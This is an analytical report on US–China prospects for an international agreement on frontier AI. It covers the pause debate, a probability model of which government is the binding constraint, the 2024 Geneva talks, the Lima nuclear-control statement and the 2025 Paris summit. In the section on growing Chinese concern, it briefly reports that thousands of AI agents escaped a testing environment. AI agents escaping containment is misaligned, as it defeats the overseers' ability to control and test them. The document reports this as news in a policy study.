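# Is Washington or Beijing the main obstacle to an international agreement on AI?

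## The claim and what it would take to be true

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many researchers, and some heads of those companies, fear that such models could slip out of human control or help small groups make biological weapons. In 2023 the British government held the first summit on the safety of these models at Bletchley Park, and proposals since then have ranged from joint declarations to a treaty that would halt development. This report uses "coordination" for all of these, meaning any arrangement by which states jointly limit, test or report on advanced AI.

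An agreement that left out either the United States or China would leave much of the danger in place, so the argument about coordination is largely about these two governments. Coordination advocates, who think an international agreement is the best way to reduce catastrophic AI risk, often blame Washington. Hawks, who think the United States should secure its lead over China and distrust Chinese offers to cooperate, blame Beijing. The governments blame each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump was warning that regulation could let China overtake America, while the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" after an American executive called for a slowdown.

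### What the advocates say

David Krueger, an AI researcher who gave the keynote at a round of protests for a pause in AI development, made the claim when he said he concentrates on America because "China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating." The blogger Scott Alexander quoted him in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* in March 2026. In Krueger's plan, the companies' leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. In his newsletter post *Stop AI Now*, the US government first decides to stop AI, then tries to broker an agreement with China and perhaps a few other key players.

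Alexander's essay is an invented argument between a supporter of a mutual pause and an opponent who keeps mistaking it for a unilateral one. The supporter argues that China is losing the race and so has more to gain from a pause than America does, that low-level discussions with Chinese scientists have gone rather well, and that President Xi has voiced some concern about AI risk, "nothing super-strong, but more than our government has done." The supporter concedes that it is "not obvious" China would agree, but wants Washington to make the offer anyway and to have a framework ready in case a frightening incident makes both governments more willing.

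Other versions go further. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay by a participant in that year's Paris summit on AI, argues that American policy "has blocked" progress towards an international safety regime. According to the essay, Washington set out to slow Chinese companies by cutting off their supply of advanced chips, but no guardrails can win global acceptance without those companies and the Chinese government. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts two events from a single week in February 2025, when Washington declined to sign the Paris declaration and Chinese researchers launched their own safety body.

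Some advocates claim much less. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out shortly before a round of talks planned for that September. It admitted that nobody knew how either government would respond to a call to slow down. It argued only that there might be an opening, and that it would be "far more foolish not to test that opening" than to try and fail.

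In Krueger's version of the claim, American refusal is currently the binding constraint on coordination, meaning that removing it would do more to make an agreement likely than removing any other obstacle. This comparison does not imply that Beijing is virtuous, or even that it would probably agree.

### What the hawks reply

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, January 2025) argues that global safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", so the United States would restrict itself while its rivals used the time to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument on 8 September 2026, in remarks that the Center for American Progress quotes: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

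The fullest version comes from Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, argues that Beijing has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or to keep them. In his account, China fears falling further behind America more than it fears a terrorist with a dangerous model. It has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese leaders also haven't lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which McGuire credits with turning fruitless American–Soviet talks into two agreements within nine months. Mark Beall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026)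 reports a remark that fits this account. When Beall mentioned the long road to American–Soviet nuclear coordination, a counterpart in Beijing answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

McGuire proposes talking only about safety while tightening export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and that Beijing would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept and honour limits on its own.

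Some hawks expect Beijing to agree to a treaty and then break it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China has a strong preference for arms control on AI, partly because "Beijing intends to cheat." They argue that the rule of law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. McGuire also doubts that China would comply, but he mainly expects it to refuse a treaty. Both views give Washington reason to be wary, but only McGuire's is a reason to think that Beijing is an obstacle to signing one.

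A different complaint has come from the community where the advocates' case developed. The 2025 post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, on LessWrong, a forum where AI catastrophe is a major concern, collected confident predictions that China would not matter. Among them was Connor Leahy's statement that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. The post asked how many people had come to favour a pause because they believed Western companies were the only serious players. Leahy replied that his remark was two years old and described the world as it then was. The post is a fair criticism of the advocates' forecasting record, but it bears less on the claim itself. If Chinese companies are close behind, an American pause on its own achieves less and Chinese consent matters more, but this doesn't show how likely China is to consent.

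### A ladder of possible agreements

"An agreement on AI" can mean very different things, and much of the dispute comes from people having different agreements in mind. The possible agreements can be ranked roughly by how much they require.

| Rung | What the two governments do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Endorse a common text that carries no legal duties or penalties | Little beyond the words |
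| Dialogue | Send officials to regular meetings about AI risks | Time, and some candour about what worries them |
| Incident channel | Keep a direct line for warning each other of a serious AI accident or misuse | Admitting accidents to a rival |
| Common testing | Test models for agreed dangers and share methods or results | Showing a rival what the models can do |
| Verified pause | Slow or halt the development of more capable models and let the other side check | Commercial and military advantage, and some secrecy |

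Most proposals from 2026 sit on the lower and middle rungs. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the two presidents need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would create political room for more. The Center for American Progress asked for an "AI red phone", an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on testing and restrictions, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement by the presidents. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each side to know enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, that suspicion is no longer an excuse to move fast. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged in September that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the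 worst dangers.

The most demanding agreement would go far beyond a hotline and look something like the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the signatories would neither build such systems nor let anyone within their jurisdiction work towards them. The draft also acknowledges a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that are working towards them, if other methods fail.

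A government may therefore accept one rung and refuse the next without contradicting itself. The R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works, recommended this to Washington in May 2026. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supported talks and crisis channels but opposed any enforceable limit, citing two precedents. The naval treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of battleships, and when Japan walked out in 1934, the remaining parties had spent years planning their fleets around limits that no longer bound their rival. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. The paper added that AI has no equivalent of tonnage to count.

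Steps toward an agreement can lack substance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that talks will be "a channel rather than a process" if leaders endorse them but no agency has the power to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

Signing an agreement that demands little shows little about whether a government would accept a more demanding one, since it would sign the first either way. Refusing to sign is stronger evidence, though the government may object to the particular text and not to cooperation in general. Chinese and American signatures on the least demanding agreements are therefore weak evidence of whether either government would accept the most demanding ones.

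### A model with two probabilities

A simple model makes "binding constraint" precise. The model is illustrative, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. For one rung of the ladder and one period, say the next two years, let *a* be the chance that Washington makes a serious offer, meaning one that is definite enough to accept and that Washington would honour. Let *c* be the chance that Beijing accepts such an offer if Washington makes it. The chance of an agreement is *a* × *c*.

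Suppose *a* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.30, so the chance of an agreement is 0.015. Adding 0.10 to *a* raises that chance to 0.15 × 0.30, or 0.045. Adding 0.10 to *c* raises it only to 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.020. If *c* is 0.02 instead, adding 0.10 to *c* raises the chance more than adding it to *a*.

| *a* | *c* | Chance of agreement | Gain from adding 0.10 to *a* | Gain from adding 0.10 to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
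| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The rule behind the table is that increasing the lower probability does more to raise the chance of agreement. A small increase in *a* raises that chance in proportion to *c*, and a small increase in *c* raises it in proportion to *a*. The same rule holds for removing an obstacle altogether, because the chance of agreement becomes *c* when *a* is 1, and *a* when *c* is 1. The advocates' claim is therefore true when *c* exceeds *a* and false otherwise.

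This condition is easier to meet than the advocates' critics tend to suppose. Beijing could be very likely to refuse, with *c* at 0.10, and Washington would still be the binding constraint if *a* were 0.05. Alexander's concession that Chinese agreement is "not obvious" is therefore compatible with the claim. But a list of American refusals isn't enough to establish the claim, because it shows that *a* is low without showing whether *c* is even lower.

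The model leaves out some things that matter to the dispute. For example, it assumes that 0.10 is equally hard to add on either side. An American campaigner can vote, lobby and march in Washington but has almost no influence in Beijing, which would be a good reason for Krueger to concentrate on America even if *c* were the lower number. His advice about where to work could therefore be sound even if the claim is false.

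The two probabilities are also not independent. Taken at face value, Bessent's remark means that *a* is low because American officials believe *c* is low, so good evidence of Chinese willingness would raise both. The Center for American Progress noticed this but also offered a gloomier reading, in which Chinese cooperation would change nothing in Washington. McGuire and the Cairo Review essay disagree about the effect of American pressure. McGuire argues that it eventually raises *c*, while the essay argues that it destroys the conditions for any agreement.

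Stating Dodge and Hochberg's objection requires a third number, *k*, the chance that Beijing keeps an agreement once it has signed. If *c* is high and *k* is close to zero, a more willing Washington would get a signed agreement that did not improve safety. The main obstacle would then be Chinese compliance or, put less accusingly, the lack of a good way for each side to verify that the other keeps its commitments. Neither government is obviously responsible for that lack. Interviewed by Douthat (2026) for *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution took a milder line than the programme's title. He said the difficulty was that trust was very low on both sides and that neither was willing to admit the other's inspectors, and he thought it "way too early" for anything like an arms-control treaty.

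Some obstacles would remain even if Washington and Beijing acted with complete goodwill. *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) raises several practical questions for supporters of a pause. Who decides that the conditions for ending it have been met, and what happens if the parties disagree? Would Washington need to impose capital controls to stop American investors from paying for data centres in third countries, or revoke researchers' passports? If those questions have no acceptable answers, *a* and *c* are both low at the top of the ladder for reasons that have little to do with the rivalry.

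### Offers that nobody made

The argument depends most on *c*, which is also the hardest number to observe. There is a record when a government declines to sign a text or turns down a meeting, but not when it would have accepted an offer that was never made. American conduct since 2024 therefore provides plenty of evidence about *a*, but *c* has to be guessed at any rung where Washington has made no serious offer.

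Another example shows how little can be inferred from "never tested". An analyst who starts by treating every value of *c* from 0 to 1 as equally likely has an average estimate of one half. Under the standard updating rule, one refused offer lowers that estimate to one third, and three refusals lower it to one fifth. If no offer is made, the estimate stays at one half, which only reflects the analyst's starting assumption. So the critics are right that an untested willingness is no proof of willingness, but they are wrong if they treat the lack of a test as proof of unwillingness. Pessimism about *c* may well be justified, but it needs other grounds.

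The LessWrong exchange contains a small example of this slip. The poster argued in the comments that Chinese companies had visibly not paused, so they must not have found the case for pausing persuasive. But a government can be conditionally willing, meaning that it would accept a limit if the other side did too and compliance could be checked. Such a government would also let its companies continue while its rival's did, and American companies have not paused either. One commenter objected to the idea that China would not follow a Western slowdown, saying it "is still your own theory", and the poster granted that China's readiness to pause was "not entirely knowable".

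The limited indirect evidence points both ways. Krueger relies on Chinese regulation. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* responds that regulating nuclear power stations doesn't show that a country wants to reduce its nuclear weapons. That seems right, and it removes much of the support for Krueger's claim. The Center for American Progress argues from the Party's interest in staying in power. A rogue model that spread chaos across China would threaten the Party's rule, and the Party probably expects such a model to come from a hurried American company before a Chinese one. That gives the Party a motive to want American AI slowed, but it is less clear whether it would accept limits on Chinese AI in exchange.

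Both sides of the argument use the fact that China is behind America. Alexander's supporter argues that the losing country has the stronger reason to stop the race, while McGuire argues that a country that thinks it can catch up will refuse anything that gets in its way. Both can be right, because they have different terms in mind. A freeze that held each country at its present level would keep China in second place, and the arms-control record McGuire cites is a decent reason to expect Beijing to refuse it. A common ceiling that China could still reach would be better for Beijing and correspondingly worse for Washington. Even for a verified pause, *c* therefore depends on the terms offered.

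The claim also depends on who makes it. Thorbecke thinks Beijing already takes the risks seriously and needs persuading that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. Some Chinese experts cited in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026) ask why a country without even a basic federal framework for AI should lead the conversation about its safety. Others say a government really worried about frontier AI would start by tightening its rules at home.

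America moves first in both Krueger's plan and the model above, but China could also make an offer, with some chance *b* of doing so and some chance *w* that Washington would accept. If all these chances are small, the total chance of an agreement is roughly *a* × *c* plus *b* × *w*, and each government can fail in two ways, by not offering and by not accepting. An offer does not have to force the other government to act. This matters for the forum question *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause?*, where one respondent answered "Definitely not", arguing that no foreign government can reliably make the United States change course. There has already been some movement on the middle rungs. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm.

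If Beijing wanted a verified pause and felt sure that Washington would refuse, it could propose one, give up almost nothing, and get the credit. Chinese silence on a verified pause is therefore weak evidence against a high *c*. For the same reason, a Chinese proposal would not be strong evidence for a high *c* unless Beijing would have to give something up if Washington accepted.

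## The Geneva talks of May 2024

Under President Biden, Washington made Beijing one offer on AI, a modest proposal for officials to meet and discuss the dangers of advanced models. Beijing accepted, and the officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Six months later, the two presidents agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. These two events are the best evidence from the Biden years of how Beijing responds when an American government wants to talk about AI risk.

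### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. In its one sentence on AI, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) reported that the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through talks between the governments. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) listed the AI talks next to a working group on narcotics and did not mention AI's risks. It also reported Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement to talk "a modest deliverable".

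Before the summit, Breaking Defense reported high hopes for a joint statement. Experts thought nuclear command and control was the ideal subject because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree," but no such pledge came. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* judged that the Americans had aimed too high, since the two governments seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was to keep discussing the nuclear question with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

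The general AI talks took another six months to arrange. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed to hold them when they met in Beijing in April 2024. American officials then described modest aims to reporters. One said in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) that the two sides would exchange views on technical risks, with an emphasis on advanced systems and no "particular deliverables". Another told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies protecting American technology, such as the chip controls of October 2022, were "not up for negotiation", although Washington was open to a channel for discussing them. A second official told the newspaper that one reason for going was that American ideas about safe AI would carry more weight in other countries "if we're seen as engaging seriously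 with the PRC".

Beijing described a wider agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a category broad enough to include chips.

### Seven hours at a hotel

The Japan Times (2024) reported that the meeting lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side. The White House (2024) and the Chinese government each published an account of it, and their lists of attendees agree. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese account.

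| | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Ministries for science and for industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the Party's foreign affairs office |
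| Subjects each side stressed | Safe and trustworthy systems; misuse of AI, including by China | A leading role for the United Nations; American restrictions on Chinese AI |

The American account described the discussion as "candid and constructive". The Chinese account was nearly as polite, but it recorded "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. It also reported that both sides presented their views on the risks of AI and how to govern it. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for holding back cooperation.

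Four participants gave a much less polite account of the talks two years later, in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (May 2026). They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and then quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

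The Economist's *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, from the same month, gives a harsher account. People familiar with the talks told the magazine that China had sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its chip controls. This is hard to reconcile with the two governments' accounts, in which the Chinese side did discuss risk. The American government had no obvious reason to invent an exchange about safety, even though official summaries play down quarrels. The Los Angeles Times account, which describes a brief, dismissive discussion of risk followed by a long complaint about chips, fits the rest of the evidence better.

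The attendance lists only partly support a related claim, that Beijing sent the wrong people. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, industry, economic planning or the internet. The Americans in charge also came from the National Security Council and the State Department. The lists don't show who spoke, so the Chinese specialists may have stayed silent for most of the day.

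In *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Center says that China's heavily "scripted" diplomacy "does not work for a novel and fluid issue like AI". Other American veterans of such talks complain in the same article that it is hard to get Chinese participants who have authority to negotiate and won't just repeat prepared points. The Americans also struggle to work out whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI.

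Center attended the talks, and his complaint is plausible. But the lack of a mandate to negotiate can't have mattered much in Geneva, because Washington had ruled out negotiating over chips and wasn't seeking any other agreement. The script was a problem because Washington wanted a frank exchange of technical views, and officials reading from approved text can't provide one.

### Why no second round followed

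Sullivan went to Beijing that August for fourteen hours of meetings. He said the two sides had discussed "work towards another round" of AI talks (White House, 2024). According to the Chinese summary in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, they agreed to hold it "at an appropriate time". The same sentence mentioned a planned video call between military commanders. By November the two presidents were welcoming contacts between those commanders, but no second AI round had taken place.

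It is not clear which government failed to pursue the matter. The Americans appear to have been keener, and the Chinese phrase sets no date. *Deep mutual distrust* gives a general reason for Chinese reluctance: Beijing has long resisted two-way negotiations with America in fields where it thinks it is behind. The broader relationship could also have got in the way. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that nobody could fully separate AI talks from it. The Economist mentions a precedent that American diplomats had in mind. In 2022 China broke off climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

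The American election then changed who was responsible for the delay. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they were "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem very interested. He is defending his own project, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the governments did not agree to restart the talks until May 2026, well over a year after he left office. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who doesn't speak for the government, had publicly called at Davos for the official dialogue to resume, according to the newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

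Neither government is wholly to blame for the two years without further talks. Until January 2025, the American government wanted another meeting and the Chinese government did not set a date. After that, if Sullivan is right, the American government stopped asking for one.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that both leaders saw a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words in its English text. Both documents add that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

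The nuclear sentence is narrower than many descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But command and control includes the systems that detect an attack, pass on warnings and present options to a leader, and under the Lima wording a government could use AI for all of these as long as a person decided whether to launch. In *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in such systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to work out more detailed rules. The statement also has no means of verification.

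Even this took a long time to negotiate. Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it took "more than a year", but in a PBS interview he said "nearly a year". The Lima summit came a year and a day after the Woodside summit, so the two figures may differ only in whether he counted the preparations for Woodside.

The Geneva dialogue may have done less to produce the statement than the newsletter claims. Sullivan and Wang had been assigned the nuclear question at Woodside, months before the AI delegations met, and the delegations' published accounts do not mention it. But the White House presented the Lima understandings as building on the AI dialogue, so the meeting may have helped a little.

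For most of 2024, China had not agreed to human control over nuclear decisions, and it is unclear why it later did. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported in September that Beijing had refused to make this commitment, and Fortune (2024) reported that China also stayed out of a military AI document with similar wording at a summit in Seoul. When a journalist in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed, he replied, "I can't speak to their decision-making" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Chinese overview gives no reason either.

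The simplest explanation, from MacCarthy and Schonander, is that each government already thought it wise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, so they only had to negotiate when and where to say so. The experts GZERO consulted similarly said that China had signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements. The American government had already committed to human control without waiting for China. If this is right, neither government gave up a military option it wanted.

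Sullivan thinks it was harder than that. He writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. By agreeing with Washington, Beijing would visibly differ from Moscow. This would make the statement a more credible signal, though Beijing gave up little by making it, and Sullivan has an interest in making his achievement look difficult. Timing may have mattered too. In Lima, Xi said he was ready to work with Biden and his successor, and the Chinese overview stressed stability during the change of government. The statement may have been a convenient way for Beijing to show goodwill, although no Chinese official confirms this motive in these accounts.

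Whichever explanation is right, the statement is poor evidence of conditional willingness, because neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The circumstances in which Beijing agreed to it are more informative. Xi complained about chip controls in Lima, as he had at Woodside, and used the phrase "small yard, high fences" for the American policy of guarding a few technologies closely. Sullivan told reporters that Biden had defended the policy and would keep it until the end of his term. Xi still endorsed the nuclear sentence, so Beijing would sometimes agree to something on AI without a concession on chips, at least when it gave up very little by agreeing.

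### Was Geneva a fair trial of Beijing?

To hawks, this episode shows that Washington was willing to talk and Beijing was evasive. The American government asked only for a conversation, and the Chinese delegates used it to complain about trade. When Washington asked for a second meeting, it got no date. It spent about a year obtaining one sentence that hardly anyone would dispute. If Beijing is this reluctant to talk, hawks can reasonably doubt that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

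That inference has some force, but Washington proposed no limits in Geneva, for itself or for China, so Beijing had none to refuse. The meeting is a reason to lower the earlier model's estimate of *c* for dialogue. It is also a reason to lower the estimate for a verified pause, because a government that regards runaway AI as theoretical is unlikely to give up much to prevent it. But the lower estimate for a pause depends on what Chinese officials believed in May 2024, and their views can change.

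Advocates can answer that a single meeting held soon after new chip restrictions was a poor test. Washington had refused to negotiate on the subject Beijing cared about most, then invited it to discuss a danger that came mainly from American companies. To Beijing, this could easily have looked like a request to help the United States keep its lead. Even a Chinese delegation that was privately worried about AI might have behaved in much the same way.

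This defence excuses too much. The restrictions are still in place, so if they made Geneva unfair, they would make any later meeting unfair too, and no Chinese refusal could ever count as evidence. The restrictions also did not stop Xi from agreeing in Lima. Chip controls seem to have made Beijing less forthcoming, but by an unknown amount. A better excuse is that the talks lasted only seven hours, which is not long for two suspicious governments that had never held official talks on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that even methods for testing models are still immature and mostly unstandardised, so technical officials have a lot to get through before they reach anything controversial.

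The advocates also reply that Chinese concern has grown, and there is decent evidence for this. Sullivan thought in 2023 that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted some form of cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans. He now says that "their level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up." Tsinghua CISS, a security policy centre in Beijing, points out that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, have recently talked in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and about evaluating its safety. *Deep mutual distrust* reports that a Chinese internet regulator warned in September 2026 of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had escaped a testing environment. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that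 models should not be allowed to keep improving themselves without human involvement.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". If he is right, Beijing is not alone, since the American official who wanted Washington to be "seen as engaging seriously" was also concerned with appearances. But that is no reason to dismiss Fedasiuk's suspicion. How much weight it deserves depends on why the Chinese delegates brushed aside runaway AI.

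Two people who worked on the American side disagree about whether the Chinese delegates meant what they said. Sullivan mostly believes them. He says Chinese officials were not as "AGI-pilled" as Americans and regarded loss of control as "a bit abstract" and less relevant to the way they saw AI spreading in China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was ever so uninterested in AGI or so ignorant of its risks. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China is not behind America by choice. The Los Angeles Times adds that Beijing has a history of claiming to be behind in negotiations and getting better terms, for example when it joined the World Trade Organization.

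If Sullivan is right, the Geneva talks reflected a belief that has since weakened, so their result is out of date. If Remler is right, the delegates' indifference was partly a bargaining position, so a change in what Chinese officials say in public is weaker evidence of a change in what they would accept. The new statements fit both accounts. Sullivan's seems somewhat more likely for 2024, when models were far less capable and officials everywhere had fewer reasons for alarm, but Remler saw the delegates first-hand.

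Center's complaint would hold whether the officials were worried or complacent, because they could be tightly scripted in either case. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University says in *Deep mutual distrust* that the Party might be ready to create a "leading group" on AI, a committee, often chaired by Xi, that makes decisions across several agencies. Such a group would at least make clear whom the Americans should talk to.

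## The Paris declaration of February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office. It was part of the series of summits that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. Coordination advocates cite Paris more than any other episode because China signed the closing declaration and the United States did not. But the declaration committed its signatories to very little, and almost none of it concerned the catastrophes that an agreement on frontier AI is meant to prevent.

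### What the signatories agreed to

The declaration was non-binding. EU member states had approved the text by 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), so the wording was largely settled before the leaders arrived.

The declaration's signatories affirm six priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They want wider access to AI, innovation without too much market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and closer international cooperation on governance. They also want AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", with safety listed as one of seven qualities.

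The actions that follow are modest. Some "founding members" had launched a platform and incubator for AI projects in the public interest. The signatories had discussed AI's energy use, welcomed an observatory to study it, and recognised a need for more observatories to study AI's effects on work. They called for a "global reflection" on governance, covering safety along with sustainable development, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. Their most definite promise, to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, was one they had already made at the United Nations.

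The signatories devote one paragraph to "Trust and Safety". They praise the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". They do not mention frontier models, loss of human control, biological weapons or safety testing. A government could have kept every promise in the declaration without changing how anyone in its territory built advanced AI.

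Some people worried about catastrophe criticized the summit and its declaration at the time. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found the declaration so vague that it urged countries not to sign. Washington therefore rejected a text that some safety campaigners also wanted governments to reject, though for very different reasons.

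France played a large part in making the text weak. According to CSIS, about 100 people from 30 countries attended the Bletchley summit, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris one. The bigger gathering suited President Macron, who wanted to attract investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, but it made consensus much harder. The French government had also deliberately moved the summit's theme from safety to adoption.

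### Two refusals

The Canadian copy of the declaration lists 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 signatories rather than 60, perhaps because one joined late. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the French presidency thought more countries might sign. The United States and the United Kingdom conspicuously did not sign.

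The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An unnamed official from a signatory country, quoted in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, also pointed to the language on multilateralism. These explanations are second-hand but plausible, because the declaration contains all these themes and the new administration was hostile to most of them.

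Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit is better evidence of what Washington thought. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the speech's best-known line, he said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Most of his examples were European. He attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors.

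Vance wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI development and not strangle it, and he said America hoped to work with the countries in the room. But he ruled out working with authoritarian regimes, which he said had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He said the administration would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities", and warned that partnering with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country in this passage, but his references to cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant China.

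Vance's speech matters more than the missing American signature in judging who is blocking an agreement. An agreement on frontier AI would probably have to restrain American companies and would certainly involve a deal with Beijing, and Vance spoke against regulation and against partnership with authoritarian governments. However, his warning was about depending on Chinese technology, which is a different matter from arms control. The United States signed nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union without wanting to depend on Soviet technology. The speech showed that the administration had little interest in limits on AI, but Vance did not refuse to negotiate limits with China, and nobody in Paris had proposed any.

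The British government explained its decision not to sign in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. When reporters suggested that Britain was following Washington, a Downing Street spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US" (The Independent, *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’*, 2025).

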